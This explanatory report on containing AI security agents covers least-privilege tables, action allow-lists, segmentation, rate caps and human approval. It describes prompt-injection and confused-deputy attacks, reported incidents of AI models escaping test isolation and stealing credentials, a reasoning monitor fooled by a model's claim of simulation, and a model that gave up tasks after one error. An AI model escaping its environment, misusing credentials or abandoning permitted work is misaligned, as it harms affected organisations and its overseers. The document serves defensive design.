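Telling the agent which tools are powerful helps to some extent. In October, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks on eight models, with each tool labelled by its level of power. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the problem. The agent tried each weaker tool once and then escalated, although retrying any of them would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege had a larger effect. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B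 completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. This was the largest improvement for any model, but nearly half the tasks were still unfinished or done with excessive power. The researchers conclude that labels complement outside enforcement but cannot replace it.

### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five classes:

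- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration: the system is insecure from the start, for example because it checks permissions once at launch and never again.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structure: errors spread through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability: nobody can reconstruct which agent caused an outcome, or why.

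The guidance illustrates privilege risk with an invented company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into doing what they could not do themselves.

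In another hypothetical case, closer to a security platform, an agent that installs software patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both.

The agencies say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what AI security platforms do, since disabling accounts is sensitive work. But the Australian agency's guidance on AI in cyber defence, from the same month, allows autonomous action that is narrow, preapproved and reversible. A firm can follow both if it judges the risk of each permission separately. The joint guidance contains expert judgement and invented scenarios, but no measurements of how much each control helps.

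Many firms are far from limiting their agents adequately. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit everything their agents do.

### What to restrict

Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. If several agents share an account, staff cannot tell from the logs which one acted, and they cannot shut one out without stopping the rest. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key not on it.

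Credentials should expire quickly, but this gives only limited protection. A 15-minute credential copied at a random moment has 7.5 minutes left on average, enough to reach about 3,300 devices at the pace reported for Stryker (about 440 devices a minute). A thief who controls the computer on which the agent runs can also keep requesting new credentials. Expiry mainly protects against someone who finds an old credential in a file or buys one weeks after it was copied. For high-impact actions, the guidance recommends issuing a credential only when the agent needs it, so that there is usually no credential to steal.

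An agent's right to read data should be separate from its right to act. Investigating an alert can require access to almost every record in the company, but it doesn't require the power to change anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) builds on an existing rule that an agent should never combine three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or send data out. A security agent that reads attackers' text in the logs, sees employees' email and disables accounts has all three. Splitting it into one agent that reads and another that acts technically satisfies the rule. But an attacker can still trick the first agent into sending the second a bad request, so the request should be simple enough for ordinary code to check.

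Permissions should also specify which machines and accounts they cover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, what it may pass to each tool and how much data comes back. For containment, the target matters most, because an agent that can isolate the payroll server has much more power than one that can isolate only a receptionist's laptop, even if the command is identical. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, software that enforces such limits. A language model drafts rules about tools and their inputs, and ordinary code checks each call against them. Any change that would widen the agent's privileges needs approval.

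An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, or alter or delete logs and backups. An agent that can edit its permissions effectively has every permission it could grant itself. The Five Eyes agencies recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges, denying them write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Backups need the same protection because the firm will depend on them if the agent or an attacker destroys data.

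### A permission table for the example firm

Suppose 9,500 of the example firm's 10,000 devices are laptops and desktops and the other 500 are servers. The platform's response agent handles cases like the payroll clerk's. The firm's systems refuse any action that the table does not permit.

| Resource | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, device and email records | Read them | Change or delete them |
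| 9,500 laptops and desktops | Isolate one | Reconnect it, erase it or run other commands on it |
| 500 servers | Propose isolation to staff | Isolate one itself |
| Ordinary employees' accounts | Suspend one and end its sessions | Create or re-enable accounts, reset passwords or change access rights |
| Administrators' and security staff's accounts | Propose suspension to staff | Suspend one itself |
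| Mailboxes | Switch off an inbox rule or quarantine a message | Send, forward or delete email |
| Firewall | Block one outside address for 24 hours | Make any other change |
| Log of its own actions | Add entries | Edit or delete entries |
| Its own permissions and settings | Read them | Change them |
| Backups | Nothing | Read, change or delete them |

These rights cover everything the payroll case needs except the new password, which staff set when they restore the account.

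A thief with the agent's credentials could still do considerable harm:

- Read records that show who works where, which machines matter and whether anyone has noticed the break-in.
- Suspend ordinary employees and isolate laptops one after another, which would stop most office work.
- Quarantine emails that warn staff about the attack.
- Block the addresses of the firm's bank or a major customer for a day.

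But the thief could not:

- Create an administrator or give an existing account more power.
- Erase a device or install ransomware on it through the agent.
- Unlock an account or reconnect a machine that staff had contained.
- Isolate the servers that the business cannot run without.
- Remove the evidence from the logs, destroy the backups or add rights to the table.

At worst, the office would probably lose a day or two of work, with its data intact. An attacker with the LocalSystem account that Microsoft's Defender uses by default could do much more damage. The table does not limit how many laptops the agent may isolate, so that limit requires a separate cap or network boundary.

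Some of these restrictions have drawbacks. Because the agent cannot reconnect machines, staff have to undo every mistake it makes. Exempting administrators from suspension is more serious, because the reported Stryker attack ran through administrator accounts, and this agent could only have proposed suspending them. The firm could let a second program, with its own credentials, suspend an administrator when the agent requests it and a fixed rule is met, for example that a new account has started erasing devices. Stealing the agent's credentials would then not be enough to suspend an administrator. At least one emergency account should stay out of reach of both programs, so that a shared fault cannot lock everyone out.

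A firm can enforce a table of permitted actions only if its products support it. If a supplier offers one broad role for all responses, the table is merely an instruction to the model, and the agent or anyone who steals its credentials can ignore it. Buyers should ask to see the system block a forbidden action.

### Choosing from a closed list

Even an agent with narrow permissions can do damage if it writes its own commands, because a command can contain more than its author intended to allow. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues describe a system in which the language model never writes one. It works in four steps:

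1. Software on each machine sends its records to a central manager, which groups related alerts into an incident.
2. The model reads the incident and picks from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the manager supplies. It also names a target, such as an address or file name.
3. The manager checks that the action is on the list and the target has the right format. It then builds the command from a template for the machine's operating system.
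4. Before the command runs, further checks confirm that it uses only approved programs and contains no destructive patterns or characters that could smuggle in another command.

If an attacker gets the model to answer with an address followed by an instruction to delete files, the format check rejects the answer because an address cannot contain an instruction. The attacker can still influence which action the model picks and which target it names.

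Koutidis and colleagues also put a filtering proxy around the model. It uses Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit to make two additional language model calls, one to check the input for planted instructions and the other to check the answer for private data.

| | Model alone | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts caught (recall) | 25.0% | 94.5% |
| Harmless log lines wrongly blocked | 0% | 0.1% |
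| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The delay is acceptable for a response that takes about a minute anyway, but far too long for checking each login. Putting a small, fast model in front of the proxy cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%.

The 94.5% figure probably overstates how well the proxy would protect a security team. Of the 200 attack texts, 150 come from general jailbreak benchmarks, which collect prompts for getting chatbots to produce harmful content, and the other 50 are disguised versions of such prompts. None was written to persuade a security model that an intrusion was routine maintenance, and cover stories of that sort succeeded against newer models in other tests.

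The action list matters more here than the filter, because it still applies when the filter misses something. In a live test, the researchers injected 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model proposed 41 actions, none of which ran because the system was in manual mode. For repeated password guessing, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For a malicious program, it correctly chose to stop a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected that command.

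The third attack used a valid employee account. The model should have proposed disabling the account, but all four of its proposals were to block the attacker's address instead. Koutidis and colleagues count this error as contained because blocking an address is an approved action. The damage the agent could do was contained, but the attacker would still have had a working account and could have signed in from another address.

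A valid command can also name the wrong target, because the format check accepts any well-formed address, including a major customer's. File deletion is also a doubtful choice for the list of automatic actions, since nobody can undo it without a backup. The example firm's table leaves out deletion and exempts important machines, but it would still let the agent suspend the wrong clerk's account.

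### A separate list for each agent

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) builds each agent from a prompt, a file of facts about the network and its own manifest. The manifest is a short file that states what triggers the agent, which actions it may request, what its report must contain and how many searches it may make. The agent can read records only through those searches and cannot run commands. Ordinary code checks its final report against the manifest before any action is taken.

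A reviewer can see what an agent is allowed to do by reading one file, its manifest. If an attacker deceives an agent whose manifest allows it only to block network traffic, the agent cannot disable an account, even if another agent in the same system can.

In 18 test runs of a simulated ransomware attack, one agent looked for machines receiving orders from an attacker and another looked for data leaving the network.

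| Outcome | Runs | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Valid report, attacker blocked | 13 | One machine infected, no files stolen |
| Malformed report, rejected | 4 | Seven machines infected, four files stolen |
| Valid report, but no attack confirmed | 1 | Seven machines infected, four files stolen |

In the successful runs, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent started work. Results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 stopped all six attacks it faced, while the smaller GPT-4o mini stopped two of six.

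Every block hit the right target, but the system did not ensure this. The design includes a check that the target appears in the records the agent has read, which would catch invented addresses. The researchers made this check only after the runs, and the software does not yet enforce it. Even if enforced, the check would miss an address that an attacker had planted in the records.

The experiment included no harmless activity, so it does not show how often the agents would block something the business needs. The success rate of 13 in 18 is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from three runs per combination of agent and model, all against the same attack.

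Model providers rejected the requests in half of the 36 planned runs. Two model names no longer worked, and a third model did not accept one of the settings. A company's agent could stop working in the same way on the day its supplier retires a model.

### Can a tightly limited agent still respond?

One objection to limiting permissions is that the agent will fail when the firm most needs it. Attackers do unexpected things, so the list of permitted actions may not include the one that would stop them. The four malformed reports in the PocketAgents experiment support this objection. In one of those runs, the model produced eight reports as it worked but left the required one out of its final answer. The system correctly refused to act, and the attack succeeded.

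A model's own caution can have the same effect. In the October test of tool choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose an overly powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of its tasks under the ordinary prompt. It usually tried each weaker tool once, received a temporary error and reported that it had failed. A security agent that did this would often leave the intruder alone until a person arrived.

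Removing unused permissions makes more sense for an office assistant than for a response agent. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one supplier's analysis in which accounts and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions, so a firm could presumably remove many without anyone noticing. But a response agent may go months without using its right to isolate a machine and then need it urgently during an attack. A firm that removes whatever the agent has not used lately could remove the rights it needs to respond.

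Evidence from real incidents looks more encouraging at first. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), two models planned responses to 200 past incidents at a financial-sector organisation, choosing from five actions. Isolating a machine or restoring it to service required approval. Stating this rule in the prompt reduced the share of plans that broke it from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A fixed program then removed all 466 unapproved actions, and the plans still covered as many of the human analysts' steps as before.

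This shows that code enforces a rule more reliably than a prompt does. It is weak evidence that enforcement does no harm, because the test could hardly have detected any. Of the removed actions, 431 were restorations, which the analysts had not recorded in any of these incidents, and the other 35 were isolations that the analysts had not carried out. Removing these actions could not reduce the overlap with the analysts' work, even if some of them would have helped.

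Temporary permissions are probably the best answer to the objection. Under the elastic scheme that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose, an agent starts with a small set of rights and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds that its owner has set in advance. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and more powerful rights cost more. The price also rises as the agent approaches the forbidden combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to act:

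price multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the three that the agent would have)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. The system refuses any loan that would result in all three. Reading a record counts even after the right to read it has expired, because the agent may still have its contents in memory.

At the example firm, an agent that had read attackers' log entries and employees' email could not borrow the right to suspend an account. It would have to pass the request to a separate agent that had read neither, which could borrow the right for ten minutes. The firm would keep most of the speed of automated response, and a thief would have few rights to use between incidents. But nobody has tested the scheme, and deciding how hard each of hundreds of rights should be to borrow could be a lot of work.

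Whichever design a firm chooses, it can measure how often the limits block necessary actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. The example firm could replay 200 past incidents against its permission table. If the table refused a necessary action in 12 of them, or 6%, staff could see which row caused the refusals and widen only that one. If eight of the 12 involved servers, the firm might let the agent isolate test servers but still bar it from isolating the payroll server.

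## Separating systems so that a compromised agent reaches few of them

Under the example firm's permission table, a thief with the response agent's credentials could still isolate all 9,500 laptops and desktops, one at a time. To limit how many machines the thief could isolate, the firm needs to restrict where each credential works and cap how fast an agent may act.

### Segments, microsegments and zero trust

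Without internal boundaries, each of the firm's 10,000 devices can try to connect to the other 9,999, and so can an intruder who takes over one of them. If firewalls divide the network into ten segments of 1,000 devices, the intruder can directly reach only 999 others.

Microsegmentation divides a network into much smaller segments, sometimes as small as a single application. If payroll runs on 20 servers, the firm can put those servers in their own segment, which accepts connections only from the payroll staff's computers. In *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), CISA recommends working in phases: choosing what to protect, finding out what depends on it, writing the rules, and only then applying them.

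Finding the dependencies between segments takes a lot of work. Ten segments form 45 pairs, while 500 microsegments of 20 devices each form 124,750. Most pairs never need to communicate, but somebody has to identify the ones that do. The Optus engineers missed one such dependency when they isolated a firewall without diverting its emergency calls.

Zero trust is an approach in which no device is trusted just because of its position on the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). A decision point evaluates each request, even one from a laptop already inside the payroll segment, by who is asking, from which device and for what. An enforcement point then allows or blocks the connection.

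Zero trust also concentrates risk in the decision point, the component that grants or refuses access. NIST warns that someone who takes over this component could approve access that the firm would otherwise refuse. NIST also warns that an attacker could trick an automated agent into misusing its privileges on the attacker's behalf, known as a confused deputy problem, and that such agents may log in with weaker proof of identity than people do.

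### One credential that works everywhere

A security platform can give an attacker a way around network segmentation. The example firm's firewalls block connections between laptops in different segments, but they have to let through the platform's commands to every laptop. If the platform uses one credential in all ten segments, whoever steals it can reach all 10,000 devices without being blocked by the firewalls. Segmentation still slows an intruder who moves from laptop to laptop. Zero trust doesn't help if its policy approves the platform's requests for every device, because it will also approve requests made with the stolen credential.

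The remedy is to divide the platform's power to act by network segment. Each segment gets its own response agent with its own credential, which devices in other segments refuse. One central system can still read and combine evidence from all segments, but it can act only by sending requests to the relevant segment's agent.

Accounts are harder to divide than devices. A company can have ten well-separated network segments but keep every employee's account in one Windows directory. An agent whose credential gives it full control of the domain controller can then control accounts in all ten segments. Windows lets administrators delegate rights over a chosen group of accounts, so each agent could be allowed to suspend only the accounts of staff in its own segment.

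The firm also has to protect the platform's control plane. If administrators open the console on the laptops they use for email, an intruder who compromises one of those laptops may be able to take over the session. The firm could instead set aside four machines for administration, with no email or web browsing, and have the console refuse every other device. A stolen password would then not be enough to get into the console. This restriction is inconvenient for an administrator who gets a call at home at 3 a.m., and it doesn't keep out an attacker who breaks into the supplier.

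### A bound on the damage

A simple formula gives the most devices that a thief can harm through an agent's credential:

devices harmed ≤ min(N, r × t)

A compromised agent can affect at most the smaller of N and r × t devices, where N is the number of devices its credential reaches, r is the hourly cap on its actions, and t is the number of hours until somebody stops it.

| Arrangement at the example firm | N | r × t | Most devices harmed |
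|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for the whole firm, no cap | 10,000 | No limit | 10,000 |
| One credential per segment, no cap | 1,000 | No limit | 1,000 |
| One per segment, 20 actions an hour, stopped after 30 minutes | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| One per segment, 20 actions an hour, stopped after 16 hours | 1,000 | 320 | 320 |
| One for the whole firm, 20 actions an hour, stopped after 30 minutes | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |

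Without a cap, even a quick stop achieves little, because a command moving at the pace reported for the Stryker wipe would reach a whole segment in under two and a half minutes.

As the last row shows, dividing the credential makes no difference to the total if the cap works and somebody stops the agent within half an hour. The division matters when the cap fails or nobody notices the theft for days. A thief limited to 20 actions an hour needs 50 hours to get through one segment, and a thief who gets around the cap still cannot leave the segment.

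A cap of 20 actions an hour limits the damage to ten devices in half an hour only if it spaces the actions out, one every three minutes. If the count resets on the hour, an attacker could take 20 actions at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. The cap should also count affected devices rather than commands, because one command to a firewall can cut off a whole segment. It doesn't prevent data theft, since an attacker can copy records without harming any device.

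Ten agents, each capped at 20 actions an hour, can together take 200. That is acceptable if a thief has only one of the credentials. But if all ten agents use the same model, they will probably all mistake the same new accounting program for malware, and they could wrongly isolate 100 devices in half an hour. A second cap of 20 actions an hour for the whole firm would reduce that to ten. Separate credentials alone would not help, because each agent would be using its own credential as intended.

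Caps also slow legitimate responses. If ransomware is spreading to 200 laptops an hour, an agent that can isolate only 20 an hour keeps falling further behind. An agent should rarely reach the cap, however. A platform that takes 300 containment actions a year averages less than one a day, far below a cap of 20 an hour. When the agent reaches the cap, either a large attack is under way or something is wrong with the agent. The count alone doesn't show which, so the platform should alert staff who can quickly raise the cap or stop the agent.

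### Where the cap and the stop switch belong

If the cap is a setting in the platform's own console, an intruder who takes over an administrator's account could raise it from 20 to 20,000, extend one agent's credential to every segment and disable the stop switch. The intruder would then control all three terms of the formula. A malfunction could also defeat the stop switch, because a crashed console may not deliver the order to stop.

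A different system, with different administrators, therefore has to enforce these limits. The identity service can revoke the agent's credentials, a gateway between the agent and the devices can count and refuse actions, and a firewall can cut the connection. This is awkward at the example firm because the platform also runs identity and the firewalls. If the same administrator accounts control everything, the stop switch isn't really outside the platform, which is another reason to keep the identity system separate.

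A gateway may also be impossible to install, because many endpoint security products connect each laptop directly to the supplier's cloud and receive commands from there. The firm could block the supplier's addresses at its own firewall, but that would also stop updates and alerts, and would not affect laptops at employees' homes. The better option is probably to ask the supplier for a cap that nobody can raise from the ordinary console. Buyers should settle this before they sign a contract.

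Stopping an agent also takes time, because somebody has to notice the problem and decide to act, and some services accept credentials they have already issued until those expire. With 15-minute credentials, that could add as much as 15 minutes, or five more devices at 20 an hour. The firm can find its real value of t only by rehearsing the shutdown.

### A design that assumes the agent is compromised

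*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes how to build such limits around agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a cluster of machines. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's decisions, so every limit has to hold whatever the agent tries to do. It has seven technical layers and a governance layer that applies to all of them.

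| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gives each agent its own short-lived credentials; an agent acting for a person cannot exceed that person's rights |
| 2. Authorisation and admission | Confines each agent to named parts of the cluster; the cluster's control interface rejects forbidden changes |
| 3. Execution isolation | Runs any code the agent writes in a temporary, sealed environment without credentials |
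| 4. Network | Blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses |
| 5. Tool mediation | Sends every action through a gateway that checks its details, counts it and logs it |
| 6. Data and secrets | Keeps passwords out of the text the model reads; separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that plans actions |
| 7. Runtime detection and response | Watches for unusual behaviour and provides the stop switch |
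| Governance | Sets approval rules, budgets and automatic stops |

These layers set all three terms of the formula. The second layer sets N by limiting each agent's role to certain "namespaces", the named parts into which Kubernetes divides a cluster. The gateway's rate limits set r. The stop switch sets t by revoking the agent's credentials, ending its sessions and cutting it off from the network. Because the agent cannot bypass the gateway, revoking its credentials is enough even if its program keeps running.

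A "circuit breaker" automatically halts the agent after several failed repairs of the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. The incident then goes to a person. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program whose real problem is a broken database.

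To stop agents from widening their own permissions, a separate team controls the link between each agent's identity and its rights in the cloud.

Several layers deliberately repeat one another's checks. In one worked example, an attacker plants a log entry containing an instruction for the agent to free capacity by shutting down a shop's checkout. If the agent tries, the gateway blocks it. If the gateway is misconfigured, or someone bypasses it with stolen credentials, the cluster's control interface blocks the shutdown instead. Podala Narasimha calls these enforcement points independent. They run on different software, but the same team may well write both sets of rules and put the same wrong assumption into each, much as CrowdStrike's validator and rule-writing tool relied on the same wrong definition.

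*Containing the Autonomous Operator* does not measure how many attacks the layers stop, how much they slow the agent or what they cost. Its table of which layer counters which threat reflects one researcher's judgement. The paper also acknowledges that no rule can determine whether a permitted action is wise.

The proposed experiments are useful in themselves. One would run the same attacks with no controls, with each layer alone, and with all layers together. Another would switch off the upper layers to see whether a lower one prevents the harm by itself. The example firm could run a small version of the second test by disabling the gateway's rules in a test segment and checking whether devices there still reject commands from another segment's agent.

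### How long a hardened network holds

Few experiments measure how much segmentation alone slows an intruder. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models did so without human help in every completed run. This result concerns a hardened network as a whole, and segmentation was at most one of its defences.

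Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
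|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still high enough to worry a defender. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no team watching it or responding. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

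AISI also made a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials. The test is therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside. It is more relevant to segmentation, which is meant to contain an intruder who is already inside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important condition, because much of the value of separation is the time it gives defenders. At a company whose security staff go home at 6 p.m., a median GPT-6.2 Astra run that began as they left would finish at about 9:24 the next morning. The fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would finish before midnight. A team on duty overnight might have had time to intervene, but the test does not show whether it would have noticed anything.

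The median delay also fell by nearly two thirds from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a firm that measures how long its boundaries hold against one model should expect a shorter time against the next. AISI tested only one network design, so its result can't show how much of the 15.4 hours came from separation rather than other defences.

AISI says both models did original security research instead of only applying known techniques. An intruder who can do that might find a flaw in the gateway or the identity service, and the bound would no longer hold. Real-world attacks have not yet caught up with the test results. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

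### Boundaries that nobody had checked

Operators may believe a system is isolated when it is not. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests that it believed were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments run with a partner, Irregular, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

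A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Individual runs across the four lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody stopped them for being on the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents only by reviewing old records, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. At 20 actions an hour, an agent left alone for 34 hours could affect 680 devices. A firm that assumes it will stop a rogue agent within 30 minutes therefore needs live monitoring.

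Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It says checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, which limited what the models could reach.

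In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs such packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to reach a company database. A tool that routinely runs untrusted code should hold no credentials that work outside its own network segment.

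The incidents also suggest what should trigger a stop switch. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught them. One kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A simple count of actions could also trigger the switch. It is cruder than either kind of monitor, but the model's arguments can't affect it.

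Anthropic and OpenAI, competitors with separate testing programmes, also had the same kind of failure through the same supplier, Irregular. CyberScoop reports that on 29 July a misconfiguration in another test involving Irregular let OpenAI models onto the internet, where they exploited a real site. Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own incidents two days earlier.

Checking the configuration would not have prevented every such escape. In a separate case OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the AI Security Institute's incident, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

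For the example firm, even a small chance that the limits fail can outweigh everything else. If q is the chance that an intruder gets past both the cap and the segment boundaries, and the worst happens in either case:

expected devices harmed = (1 − q) × 10 + q × 10,000

With q at 1%, the result is about 110 devices, 100 of them from the case where the limits fail. Halving the cap to ten actions an hour lowers the total only to about 105, while halving q lowers it to about 60. Once a reasonable cap is in place, the firm should therefore focus on testing the boundaries.

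AI models can help find configuration errors that weaken the separation between systems. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for such errors in a test copy of its own research platform. It found several real problems, including a previously unknown error in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Such an error could make separate credentials useless.

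As a simpler check that needs no AI, the example firm could place a spare laptop in each segment and have each of the ten agents try to isolate the laptops in the other nine segments. All 90 attempts should fail. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the network or the supplier updates the platform, because either could reopen a closed path.

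## Keeping people in the decisions

Permissions, caps and network boundaries limit what an agent can do, but a permitted action can still be a bad one. The response agent at the example firm is allowed to isolate any laptop, including the one the finance director is about to use to present the annual results. Somebody in the office probably knows about the presentation, but that information probably isn't available to the agent. The firm has to decide which actions need a person's approval first.

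### Before, during a delay, or afterwards

If a security platform needs human approval to act, it does nothing until someone approves. This protects the business from the platform's mistakes, but if nobody answers a request at 3 a.m., the intruder stays connected until morning.

With a veto period, the platform announces an action and carries it out after, say, ten minutes unless someone objects. This gives an intruder ten minutes, rather than the whole night that waiting for approval could allow. But the veto does little good if nobody is likely to read the notice in time.

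With review afterwards, the platform acts immediately, and staff check the action later and reverse it if it was wrong. This is the fastest arrangement, but it works only if reversing the action also undoes its harm, which was impossible for the emergency calls that failed at Optus.

### Choosing by reversibility and reach

In most cases, how much human oversight an action needs depends on how completely staff can undo it and how many people depend on whatever it touches. If staff can undo an action within minutes and it affects one person, the platform can act first. If the action is just as reversible but interrupts a whole team, a veto period is reasonable. A person should approve any action that staff cannot undo, or that stops something the business cannot run without. Two people should approve an action that is irreversible and affects many people.

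| Action at the example firm | Can staff undo it? | Who is affected | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Review afterwards |
| Suspend one ordinary account | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Review afterwards |
| Isolate a test server | Yes, though running tests are lost | A team of 30 programmers | Ten-minute veto period |
| Isolate the payroll server | Yes, but a missed payday stays missed | All employees | Approval by one person |
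| Delete a suspicious file from one laptop | Only from a backup | One employee | Approval by one person |
| Wipe all 10,000 devices | No | Everyone | Approval by two people; the agent cannot request it |

The reasoning behind the table is a comparison of two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, L the further damage an attacker would do while the platform waited, and D the damage a wrong action would do before someone reversed it. Acting immediately is better when:

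p × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose the platform is 64% sure that an attack is real. If waiting to isolate a laptop would cost $2,000 in a real attack and isolating it wrongly would cost $100 in lost work, the expected loss is $1,280 from waiting and $36 from isolating, so the platform should act. If waiting to isolate the payroll server would cost $20,000 but isolating it wrongly on payday would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $12,800 from waiting and $72,000 from isolating, so the platform should ask a person for approval. It would need to be about 91% sure before isolating that server on its own. These dollar amounts are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate these losses, but it can usually tell which is ten times larger.

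The approval rule has to cover the running total as well as each action. If it checked only individual actions, the agent could isolate 9,500 laptops in a row, because each isolation would be allowed on its own. Once the agent reaches its cap of 20 actions an hour, the next isolation should need a person's approval, even though it is identical to the first.

### SENTINEL-RL

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, September 2026) describes a system that applies a similar rule. The system stores a network's logins as a graph that connects computers and accounts. When one computer makes more than 25 logins in ten seconds, a model trained by trial and error chooses which records to check and decides when it has enough evidence for a verdict. One language model writes the explanation for staff, and another checks whether the evidence supports the proposal.

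What happens next depends on the action:

- Searching logs and other read-only steps run without a person.
- Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically once the critic accepts it.
- Disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of the network waits until a person clicks to approve it.

The system attaches a rollback script to every proposed action, so staff can reverse the action with one click. It also tries containment actions on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server. A kill switch returns everything to simple rule-based monitoring in under a minute.

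The design treats disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although staff can normally reconnect it easily. That is cautious but defensible, because the lost working time cannot be recovered. It is less clear how much the system does without human approval. The paper also says that no change to infrastructure happens without a person's click, which is hard to reconcile with automatic containment.

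The researchers tested the system on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a test team.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Loading about one day of logins (24 million connections) | 14.2 minutes |
| Average time to raise an alert | 2.31 seconds |
| Precision on eight days the model had not seen | 91% |
| Share of attacks found in those eight days | 87% |
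| Median time from first sign to a recommendation on screen | 6.33 seconds |

None of these tests ran a rollback script, the simulated network or the kill switch. The trained model chooses only investigative steps and a verdict, so the tests did not cover choosing a containment action either. The safety features are sensible proposals that still need to be tested.

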